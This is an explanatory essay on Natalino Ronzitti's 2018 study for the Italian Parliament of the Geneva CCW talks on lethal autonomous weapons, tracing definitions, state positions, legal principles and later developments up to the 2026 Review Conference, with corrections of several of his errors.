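# Natalino Ronzitti on the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

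## Who is Natalino Ronzitti, and what was he assessing?

Natalino Ronzitti, an Italian international lawyer, assessed the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for the Italian Parliament in March 2018. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through annexed protocols. The talks had produced no rules by the time of Ronzitti's assessment.

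### The author and his study

Ronzitti is emeritus professor of international law at LUISS University in Rome and an advisory expert of the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign policy research institute also in Rome. According to IAI's profile, *Natalino Ronzitti*, he has advised Italy's foreign and defence ministries and been legal adviser to the Italian mission to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. He is also a member of the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers.

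Most of his work concerns the use of force and the law of war. *Mr. Natalino Ronzitti*, from the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, lists a 1985 book on the armed rescue of nationals abroad and edited volumes on maritime terrorism, the Chemical Weapons Convention and air warfare. He taught at the University of Pisa and the Naval Academy in Livorno before LUISS, and often represented the Italian state in international settings, according to the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Divieto dell'uso della forza nelle relazioni internazionali* (2010), which announced a lecture for his seventieth year. He came to autonomous weapons from the general law of weapons and disarmament, and he writes much more about treaties than about how the machines work.

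Ronzitti's *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* ("Use and development of autonomous weapons", 2018) covers the whole subject in twelve pages. IAI's catalogue lists it as Note 81 in a series that the institute prepares with Parliament and the foreign ministry. Notes are short briefs on a single topic, while larger questions are covered in longer reports. According to IAI's *International Relations Observatory*, the intended readers are ministry staff, diplomats and members of parliament, especially those on the defence and foreign affairs committees and in delegations to bodies such as NATO's parliamentary assembly.

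The purpose was to give those readers an account of an ongoing debate, beginning with the definition of the weapon. Ronzitti starts from how states have dealt with other weapons. Sometimes they have relied on general principles, sometimes banned a weapon's use but not its possession, and sometimes banned its manufacture and possession as well. They have done so by treaty, by custom that grew out of treaties, or by declarations with no legal force. He leaves aside what he calls futuristic and catastrophic versions of the subject and treats the military use of artificial intelligence as a real problem. According to a disclaimer on the last page, the opinions are those of the institute alone, but the text carries Ronzitti's name, and on at least one contested point of law he writes "in our opinion".

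His known views on the talks date from March 2018, as no later text by him on them is known. IAI's list of publications on the subject includes only one item by him on autonomous weapons, the 2018 study. The seventh edition of his textbook on the law of armed conflict came out in 2021. It covers practice up to early that year and adds short paragraphs on the conduct of war, according to IAI's *Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati* (2021). Its table of contents has no heading for autonomous weapons, though the sections on means of combat may well mention them.

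### How the convention works

The CCW consists of a framework convention and a set of protocols. According to the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, the convention contains general provisions on how states join, amend and add to it, while the protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. Both are based on two older customary rules, which the protocols apply to particular devices. *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies these rules as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

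The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols. Protocol I forbids weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II regulates landmines and booby-traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons. States later added Protocol IV (1995), which prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V (2003), which deals with explosive remnants of war. An agreement on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol.

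Under Article 4 of the treaty, officially translated in Switzerland as the *Convenzione sul divieto o la limitazione dell'impiego di talune armi classiche* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols and may add others at any time. Each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound by it among themselves. The convention originally applied to wars between states, but a 2001 amendment extended it to internal conflicts for the states that accept the amendment.

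This design makes the CCW easy to join but hard to extend. All parties must agree before the convention gains a new protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The parties work by consensus, so a decision passes when no participating state formally objects. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) puts the number of states in the autonomous weapons talks at 128, and any one of them can block a decision.

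### Two kinds of meeting

In April 2013, before the CCW took up the subject, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that favoured a moratorium on producing and developing autonomous weapons. The Red Cross committee held expert conferences in 2014 and 2016. The CCW held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed in 2017.

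Ronzitti carefully distinguishes the informal meetings from the group of governmental experts. At the informal meetings, independent experts explained the subject to the delegations, who could ask questions or state their government's official position, but the meetings could not make decisions. In a group of governmental experts, participants express their government's opinion, or at least its general direction, so their arguments may carry over into a later conference that writes binding rules. The group's 2017 session therefore gave members of parliament better evidence of where states stood, and Ronzitti bases much of his account on the working papers that governments submitted to it.

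He mistakenly places the informal meetings and the 2017 session within the Conference on Disarmament, and writes of that body's members taking part. The meetings belonged to the CCW, and the Conference on Disarmament is a separate body with its own members and rules. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, an index of meetings by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists the governmental experts' sessions on LAWS under the CCW. The two are easy to confuse, since both meet in Geneva and the same diplomats often serve in both. Robert in den Bosch, the subject of Le Poidevin's article, for example, is the Dutch representative to the Conference on Disarmament and also chairs the CCW group. The mistake is still a little surprising from a former legal adviser to Italy's mission in Geneva.

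The error could mislead readers about which states took part and which body could open negotiations, but it does not affect Ronzitti's legal argument, which does not depend on the Conference on Disarmament. He correctly reports that a CCW Review Conference, the periodic meeting that sets the convention's programme, created the governmental group in 2016, and he treats any eventual agreement as a CCW protocol.

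### What existing law already required

According to the Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, participants at the first informal meeting acknowledged that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to all new weapons. They could not agree on whether existing law already made autonomous weapons illegal or would permit them in some circumstances.

In Ronzitti's view, autonomous weapons would be lawful only if they complied with two principles of international humanitarian law, distinction and proportionality. This law governs how armed conflict is fought, whatever the reasons for the war. He takes most of his rules from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 35 of the Protocol, belligerents do not have an unlimited right to choose their means of combat.

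Ronzitti loosely describes proportionality as requiring a belligerent to use no more violence than it needs to destroy the enemy's resistance. Article 51 of the protocol more specifically forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so someone has to weigh harm against a very different kind of thing, military advantage, for each attack. Ronzitti does not discuss the serious question of whether a machine could do this.

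Ronzitti thinks distinction is probably the more critical of the two. A belligerent must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and direct its attacks only at military targets. For an autonomous weapon, he says, designers must therefore provide systems that can tell military from civilian targets, and a device that breaks off the attack if an apparently military target turns out to be civilian while the weapon is in use. He considers this highly problematic, perhaps impossible, without human intervention.

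The second demand has a firm basis in Article 57 of the protocol, which Ronzitti does not cite. The article requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. This demand is also the harder one to meet. Recognising a military lorry from stored patterns is easier than noticing that the lorry has stopped and children are climbing out, and concluding that the first identification no longer holds. Designers cannot list in advance everything that ought to change the weapon's assessment. Ronzitti offers no technical evidence and names no system or trial. His "perhaps impossible" is a lawyer's estimate of the machines of 2018, and better machines could weaken it, unlike a purely moral objection.

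The United States took a much more favourable view at the time. Ronzitti reports that, in its papers for the 2017 session, it argued that autonomous weapons could in principle comply with the law of armed conflict better than other weapons because they are precise and can self-destruct. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a weapon may hit its target more accurately than a soldier would and still be unable to tell when it should no longer attack that target.

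Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Ronzitti counts autonomous weapons as new for this purpose. He notes that some lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which would extend it to states outside the protocol, such as the United States. The United States does carry out legal reviews, while some parties to the protocol carry out none.

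He also wants the review to be broad. Much of the discussion had stressed the ban in Article 35 on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In his opinion, that rule adds to the other rules of humanitarian law rather than replacing them, so a reviewer should test an autonomous weapon against every relevant rule. This is sensible, because the worry about these weapons is more about whom they injure than about the kind of injury they cause. The weakness of the review is that each state examines its own weapons.

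Some participants in the debate had invoked the Martens clause against autonomous weapons. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by the written rules remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Ronzitti agrees that the clause would apply if states never agreed on specific rules for autonomous weapons, but doubts that so general a clause can replace such rules.

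The CCW's history supports his view. The convention's preamble repeats the clause almost word for word, but its parties still saw a need for separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and lasers. A general appeal to humanity gives a military lawyer little to apply when assessing a particular weapon, and two governments can invoke public conscience to support opposite conclusions.

Ronzitti gives little legal weight to the objection that most wars involving autonomous weapons would be unequal because only a few states would be likely to have them. No rule of humanitarian law requires equal arms, so a state could use these weapons against an enemy that had none, provided it respected the other rules. He also points out that an autonomous weapon need not be a physical machine. Malicious software could find and attack an enemy's systems without direction, and disable a dam's controls or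 a missile defence. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, does not deal with autonomous cyber weapons.

He is more worried about responsibility after an unlawful attack, though the state's position is clear enough. A state that uses an autonomous weapon in breach of the law of armed conflict is internationally responsible and must make reparation, including compensation for the damage. The weapon's technical novelty doesn't change this, because a state is responsible for the weapons it uses.

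Individual responsibility differs from state responsibility because a domestic or international court imposes a criminal penalty on a person. Ronzitti considers the manufacturer, the people who planned the weapon's use, the programmer who wrote the algorithms, and the operator who pressed the button. He asks who would be responsible for a malfunction or a programming mistake, but leaves the questions open. The experts at the informal meetings had also raised them without finding an adequate answer. One difficulty is that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An operator who launched the weapon in good faith would have neither, and a programmer who made an honest error usually wouldn't either. A state might therefore owe compensation for a massacre for which no court could convict anyone.

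## What did he think the talks had achieved, and what held them back?

Ronzitti thought that by March 2018 the talks had produced little beyond a workable agenda, mainly because delegations could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. His view was fair at the time, but in September 2026 the governmental experts agreed on a description of these weapons, which removes a good part of the main obstacle he identified. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much control people must keep.

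### The informal meetings of 2014–2016

The CCW's parties decided in 2013 to hold the first informal meeting, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and gave it no task beyond discussing the new technology. Ronzitti found two points of agreement in the material from the three meetings: limits on autonomous weapons should not harm civilian uses of artificial intelligence, and any development of the weapons must comply with international humanitarian law. Governments gave up little by agreeing to either point, because no delegation wanted to hurt its own civilian industry and humanitarian law already applied to whatever weapons states built.

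States disagreed on whether a treaty was desirable. Britain and the United States argued that the weapons could not be regulated because they did not exist. Other states wanted to ban their development in advance, and cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Opponents of a ban replied that the protocol forbids only lasers meant to blind permanently, not the many that might blind someone by accident. This is a fair point about how wide a ban should be, but it doesn't support the argument that weapons must exist before they can be regulated, since states adopted the laser protocol before blinding lasers had come into regular use.

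Ronzitti concluded from these meetings that a definition was still premature. Some participants had suggested focusing instead on autonomy, the capacity to select and attack a target without human intervention. Others raised predictability, or whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do. Switzerland proposed a working definition so that delegations could continue their discussion before settling the wording of a treaty.

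### The conclusions of November 2017

The governmental experts reached consensus on several conclusions at their first session, though these were provisional because the group was to meet again for about ten days in 2018. In Ronzitti's summary, they agreed that the CCW was a suitable place for the subject because states can add protocols as weapons change and because the convention balances humanitarian and military needs. They also agreed that humanitarian law governs all weapons, including those in development. Since states are responsible for any weapon they use in war and must ensure accountability for lethal force, the experts concluded that the group had to examine the human element in the use of LAWS. They agreed that regulation should not hold back civilian research. Because the technology was moving quickly, they thought the group should keep it under review, consider its technical,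 military, legal and ethical sides, and study further how people and machines interact.

Ronzitti thinks these points are clearly about method. The experts had not sketched a definition, decided whether autonomous weapons already existed or resolved the problem of responsibility. He does not blame them, saying it could hardly have been otherwise, and he considers the points essential for judging whether it is time for new law. He also warns against neglecting the ethical questions, since a machine would be deciding whether a person lives or dies.

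His verdict holds even though two of the conclusions are statements of law, namely that humanitarian law applies and that states are responsible for their weapons. Both follow from existing rules, as his own legal analysis shows, and a government could accept them without changing any of its plans.

### Three definitions and a ship's gun

Ronzitti calls the definition of an autonomous weapon the preliminary obstacle, and asks how anyone can regulate an object whose outline is unclear. He also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, which somewhat weakens his argument. The comparison is limited, though, because governments in 1968 knew which bombs they meant, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons could cover a large number of weapons already in service or none at all, depending on the definition.

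He sets out three definitions, including those of the Red Cross committee and the US Defense Department. The committee counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention, and it reads "select" broadly to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The Defense Department's definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override.

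Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, classifies robots by the human's role in the decision "loop". A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop chooses and attacks targets by itself, while a supervisor watches and can override it. A robot with the human out of the loop acts without any human input, and Ronzitti says Human Rights Watch counts only this kind as autonomous.

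The three definitions all refer to autonomy, the selection and attack of a target, and the absence of human intervention. Ronzitti shows that people interpret each of these elements differently. "Autonomy" can refer to a machine's independent decision or to the process leading to that decision. "Selection" can mean picking out a single target, or working from a list of targets and planning the attacks on them. "Without human intervention" is the most disputed phrase. Some delegations take it to mean that no person is involved in using the weapon, and others that people are involved but lack meaningful control. Under the first reading, hardly any weapon counts as autonomous, because somebody has to switch it on.

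The term "attack" is less of a problem because Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines it as violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A purely defensive weapon can therefore still count as an autonomous weapon.

Whether a warship's close-in gun counts as autonomous depends on these readings. Ronzitti mentions the American Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the Russian AK-630 and the Italian Dardo, which protect ships against incoming missiles. The crew programs the gun and turns it on. Its radar then searches for fast objects heading for the ship, its computer picks out the threats, and the gun fires without waiting for an order, since a sailor would have only seconds to give one. According to a Naval War College study he cites, forty-five countries own such systems. The study does not count them as autonomous, because a human programs and operates them.

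Under the Red Cross definition the gun is autonomous, since it searches, tracks and attacks without help. It is also autonomous under the American definition, even though the sailor can stop it. This is hard to reconcile with the American position in the same talks that no autonomous weapons existed. Under Human Rights Watch's categories, the gun is not an autonomous weapon while a sailor watches the screen with a hand near the switch, but it becomes one, with no change to its software, if the sailor leaves it running unattended. A lawyer who required the machine to make an independent decision might exclude the gun in both cases, because it only applies fixed rules about speed and direction.

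The Patriot, a land-based air defence missile system, is even harder to classify. Ronzitti, citing a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that its crew can run it manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically. A definition based on what a weapon can do would always cover the Patriot, while one based on how people use it would cover the Patriot only when its crew ran it in certain modes.

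Ronzitti leans towards leaving such systems out. He separates autonomous weapons from highly automated ones, but admits that nobody had fully worked out the difference. He also excludes remotely piloted drones, and mines, which explode on contact without selecting a target.

### Where governments stood in 2017

The positions in the governments' working papers for the 2017 session differed even more. Russia said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that the lack of a definition could cause confusion. According to Ronzitti, Russia would have preferred to continue the informal meetings but did not block the consensus that set up the governmental group.

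The United States also said that the weapons did not exist, though it submitted two much more detailed papers. It distinguished autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classifies certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as semi-autonomous in this sense. The United States opposed a working definition, arguing that it could not serve as a model for applying humanitarian law.

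Belgium proposed the most restrictive criteria for defining an autonomous weapon. The weapon would have to choose its targets and decide whether to wound or kill with complete independence at every moment. Nobody could control it remotely or switch it off once it was running, and nobody could fully predict its effects. Armies seem to have little reason to buy such a weapon, so states could easily sign a ban on it, but the ban would not affect any weapons they already have.

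Switzerland's working definition was at the other extreme, covering any weapon system that could even partly take over a task that humanitarian law regulates when a human does it, notably choosing targets. This clearly includes the ship's gun, and perhaps some systems that only propose targets to an officer.

The Dutch working definition describes a weapon that an army might actually want. A human decides to deploy it, knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun, and the weapon then selects and attacks targets that match criteria set beforehand. The ship's gun meets most of this definition and falls outside it mainly because the crew can still switch the gun off.

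So the claim that LAWS do not exist depended largely on each speaker's definition. Ronzitti recognizes this, writing that if one accepts a restrictive definition, there are none. He puts France, the United States, Britain and Human Rights Watch on that side. They had very different reasons, since Human Rights Watch wanted a ban before the weapons arrived, while the governments could use the claim to argue that there was nothing to regulate yet.

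Ronzitti is less convincing on working definitions. He accepts that they help the talks, but says that such definitions of convenience can have no place in a legal rule. This is true of the Swiss definition, which marks out a field for discussion and is so broad that a ban based on it would outlaw guns that protect sailors. But it goes too far as a general claim, because the Dutch definition is already almost precise enough for a treaty. Negotiators can also take provisional wording, argue over it for a few years and adopt what survives. A definition fails as law when a commander cannot tell which weapons it covers, and a provisional definition can be clear about that.

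### The Guiding Principles of 2019

The CCW's parties endorsed eleven Guiding Principles on LAWS in November 2019, after Ronzitti wrote his study. Several repeat the 2017 conclusions almost unchanged, namely that humanitarian law applies fully, that the CCW is an appropriate framework, and that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

The principles on responsibility go further than the 2017 text. Humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and armed forces must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principles also include the legal review of new weapons, which is not in Ronzitti's list of the 2017 conclusions. States should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. Another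 principle is that the technology should not be described as if it were human. In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle to the ten from the year before. Under it, the purpose of interaction between people and machines is compliance with international law.

The principles went beyond procedure, but they left the main questions of 2017 open. They don't define LAWS, and they refer to the "potential" development and use of LAWS, so a government could endorse them and still maintain that no such weapons existed. They are also not binding. Campaigners for a treaty did not accept them as a substitute, and objected that none of the eleven required meaningful human control over an attack. This criticism is accurate, because the term "human-machine interaction" can mean almost anything, including a single press of a button hours before the weapon finds its target.

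### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties instructed the governmental group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without first deciding what kind of instrument it would be (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew up a "rolling text" and revised it repeatedly over three years.

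The definition remained difficult until the end. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) still listed it among the key disagreements and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, but that wording was later dropped. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the Chair asked delegations not to touch the paragraph because he was still thinking about it, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

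The group adopted its report the next day. Paragraph 25, as quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and to do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

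The Chair put several explanations on record before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered proposals about purpose but had not adopted them. A weapon still counts if people have given it only a class of targets and it decides which objects in that class to attack. The case is different if the personnel have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

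On this reading the ship's gun is a lethal autonomous weapon. Its crew gives it only a class of targets, and it finds, chooses and fires on individual targets without an operator's help. Its makers may have built it to stop missiles, but it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. The text is therefore much closer to the American and Red Cross definitions than to the Belgian one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) had already called this kind of definition the predominant view.

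This addresses much of what troubled Ronzitti. Delegations now share a description of their subject, based on what the weapon does. They reached it without defining "autonomy", the concept he most wanted them to clarify. The dispute over "without human intervention" is also narrower, because the phrase now refers to the person operating the system. A weapon can still meet the definition even though an engineer wrote its software or an officer set its target criteria.

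His doubt about working definitions is still partly justified, though. The Chair called paragraph 25 "a working characterization". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and does not prejudice later views, according to the same United Nations transcript. A government that dislikes the definition can reopen it in any treaty negotiation.

Sari also doubts that the wording is tight enough. The old phrase about functional integration limited the definition to components with a real link to the weapon. It would exclude, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can fire without it. The Chair thinks "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari disagrees. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a computer somewhere else may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, in combinations that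 change from hour to hour. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the definition, read literally, could cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to such an attack, and states might then have to put it through a legal review. Ronzitti worried about an object without clear limits, and for networks the limits are still rather unclear.

The claim that LAWS do not exist has become much harder to defend, though people discussing it still mean different things. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate said during the final session that the weapons were already in use, and the Red Cross delegate referred to "existing autonomous weapons". But Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm in August whether weapons able to target people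 without human intervention had ever been used. The statements are compatible if the Red Cross delegate meant air defence guns and the August question was about machines that seek out and attack people.

The rest of the text covers more than the 2019 principles. The Chair's summary is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later. The text confirms that humanitarian law applies and sets out related prohibitions and regulations. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of LAWS is lawful, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how the weapon will behave and what effects to expect. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

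Control was the most contentious of these subjects. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control". Israel welcomed the reversed order because the old phrase might suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate argued that nobody can intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away, and that constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. The Red Cross replied in effect that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, which need not mean controlling the machine directly. It therefore wanted firm limits on targets and on the number of engagements, as the United Nations transcript records.

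The Red Cross position seems more useful, since it allows for the ship's gun and still lets a lawyer check where the gun may fire, for how long and at what. But not all the governments have accepted it. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and Russia said after the adoption that each state should decide for itself on the forms of control. The disagreement Ronzitti found in the definition, over the phrase "without human intervention", is now about the rules.

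To reach consensus, the Chair also deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, although it still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly says that the report from the talks does not reflect all the progress made but is enough to start negotiations. That decision fell to the Review Conference in November.

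The text does least to solve the problem of individual responsibility, which Ronzitti had left open. A chain of command makes it easier to show who ordered an attack, but it does not help a court convict an operator or programmer who acted in good faith. The elements are also not binding law.

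## Did he favour a ban, a binding protocol or a political declaration?

Ronzitti did not choose between a ban, a binding protocol and a political declaration. He came closest to favouring a protocol that would forbid some autonomous weapons and leave others lawful, but he raised this only as a possibility. His only firm advice was that states should not negotiate outside the CCW. That advice was reasonable in 2018 but has become harder to defend, because the Review Conferences of 2021 and 2026 both ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty.

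### Legal force and content

In his conclusion, Ronzitti says states face two separate choices. They must decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol or only issue a political declaration, a statement of principles that creates no legal obligations. They must also decide whether to prohibit autonomous weapons altogether, including their manufacture and development, or to regulate their use. A binding protocol could permit most of the weapons under conditions, and governments could promise in a declaration never to build any. Public debate often combines the two choices in phrases such as "a treaty to ban killer robots".

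In 2017 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, wanted a legally binding instrument. Its paper, presented by Bolivia, listed the conclusion of such an instrument among the subjects for the talks, along with the danger of an arms race. According to Ronzitti's summary, the movement did not specify a total ban. Its interest in law is understandable, since few of its members could expect to own autonomous weapons soon and many could imagine facing them.

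Seven campaign groups coordinated by Human Rights Watch wanted a binding sixth protocol that would ban the development of LAWS. They argued that states could already conclude one, that a definition was available, and that existing humanitarian law was not enough. They were too optimistic about the definition, since delegations did not agree on even a working description until September 2026.

France and Germany proposed a political declaration. They thought a legal text premature because the technology did not yet exist, but they wanted governments to accept some limits before it did. Under their proposal, humanitarian law would apply in full, and humans would take the final decision and keep control while the weapon was in use. All states, including those not party to Additional Protocol I, would carry out legal reviews of new weapons with complete transparency. This went further than existing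 treaties, because Article 36 of the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews. Governments will often accept in a declaration what they would refuse in a treaty, but a declaration does not legally bind them.

Britain and the United States opposed a treaty because, in their view, the weapons did not exist. Britain instead offered a national policy of always keeping its weapons under human control and supervision, even if a particular weapon could operate autonomously. The United States also argued that autonomy might improve compliance with the law. That argument has lasted better than the claim that the weapons did not exist, because it still applies once they do.

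The Netherlands opposed even a moratorium on autonomous weapons, because military and civilian research overlap so much that a pause could hold back civilian work. But it also thought that states should not develop those that lack meaningful human control, so its position does not fit neatly into any of these camps.

Ronzitti reports the disagreement over which instrument to adopt without taking a side, and calls the choice between prohibition and regulation unresolved. He suggests that the Italian Parliament return to an earlier motion for an international moratorium, but mainly to get the government's attention. The only hints that he prefers binding rules are that he doubts the Martens clause can replace specific rules, and that he explains the procedure for a protocol but not for a declaration.

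### The laser protocol as a model

Ronzitti suggests the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a possible model. He calls it Protocol V in his conclusion, though earlier in the study he correctly calls it Protocol IV. He says it forbids only the use of laser weapons whose sole purpose is to cause permanent blindness.

The ban is wider than Ronzitti says. Article 1 of Protocol IV covers lasers specifically designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Under his version, a manufacturer could escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second combat function, such as damaging a tank's sights. Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer these weapons to anyone. It does not forbid making or keeping them, so he is right that the protocol falls well short of a total prohibition.

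He leaves out a provision that makes the protocol a better model than his summary suggests. Besides banning a narrow class of weapons, the protocol requires parties, under Article 2, to take all feasible precautions, including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with the much larger class of lasers that remain legal. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use.

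Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want something similar. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the Review Conference of November 2026, said afterwards that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

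The comparison fails in one respect, because Protocol IV identifies the forbidden weapons by the injury their designers intended, whereas the definition of September 2026 does not depend on intent. Much of the danger also depends on where a commander uses the weapon. A drone that searches for radar transmitters may be harmless to civilians over open sea but dangerous in a city, and no rule about its design can separate these cases. A ban on weapons meant to attack people is closer to the ban on blinding lasers, because designers choose what the weapon is built to recognise.

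States also lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because their armed forces had not yet come to rely on them. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, and the same three governments are developing them.

### How states would adopt a sixth protocol

According to Ronzitti, a party can propose a conference to negotiate a new protocol if at least eighteen parties agree. A conference of the parties then adopts the protocol, which enters into force six months after at least twenty states have ratified it.

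His first step is materially wrong. Under Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any single party may propose a protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. He must call one if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree. The minimum of eighteen mattered only while the treaty had fewer than 34 parties. It now has 128, so a majority is 65.

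Article 8 lets all states participate fully in the conference, so North Korea could attend even though it has never joined the CCW. A Review Conference can also consider a new protocol without these preliminary steps, and states adopted the laser protocol at one in 1995.

Ronzitti is right about the last step, entry into force. Under Article 5 a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states, less than a sixth of the current membership, have notified their consent to it. A protocol is therefore easy to bring into force once a conference has adopted it, though getting it adopted is difficult.

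Ronzitti writes that the conference should adopt a protocol by consensus but that this "is not a permanent rule". Formally he has a point, because Article 8 does not mention consensus. It provides that states adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself. The consensus requirement comes from rules of procedure and long practice, and a new conference could in theory write different rules.

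In practice this offers little hope to a frustrated majority. The 1980 conference adopted the convention by consensus, so a government that wants to keep its veto can cite Article 8 and object to any new rules of procedure. In November 2026 the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), but they kept deciding by consensus, so the habit seems to be stronger than the rule.

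Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of parties could at least call a conference, even if Russia and the United States objected. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the 2026 Review Conference. If those states are CCW parties, about two thirds of them would be enough to call one. At the conference, they would still face both governments and the same dispute over consensus.

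### The case against leaving

Ronzitti thinks a protocol would have little effect if few states joined it or if the states with the most advanced technology did not ratify it. He therefore advises against an ad hoc conference like the one that produced the treaty on cluster munitions.

That treaty came about because states at the CCW's 2006 Review Conference could not agree to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions. The UN record of the meeting shows that Austria's delegate also regretted the lack of a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines after five years of intensive work. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and in May 2008 they adopted the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions.

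The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as one would expect from Ronzitti's argument. Ukraine is not a party either. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, so the treaty has changed very little for civilians in eastern Ukraine. Lithuania, worried about Russia, left the treaty in 2025.

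Ronzitti's argument does not account for the more than a million cluster munitions that members of the treaty banning them have destroyed. Supporters of such treaties reply that they can also influence governments and companies that never sign. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 and blamed the political climate, among other things. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to that climate. But an army has a reason to look for alternatives to a weapon if it may not buy it and its allies may not store it on their territory.

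The CCW's parties tried again for a protocol on cluster munitions in 2011, this time with American, Russian and Chinese support. Some fifty states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, refused because the draft would have permitted weapons they had already banned. Because the CCW decides by consensus, their refusal blocked the draft. This protected the stricter rule, but it also meant that the major military powers, which might have accepted modest limits, accepted none.

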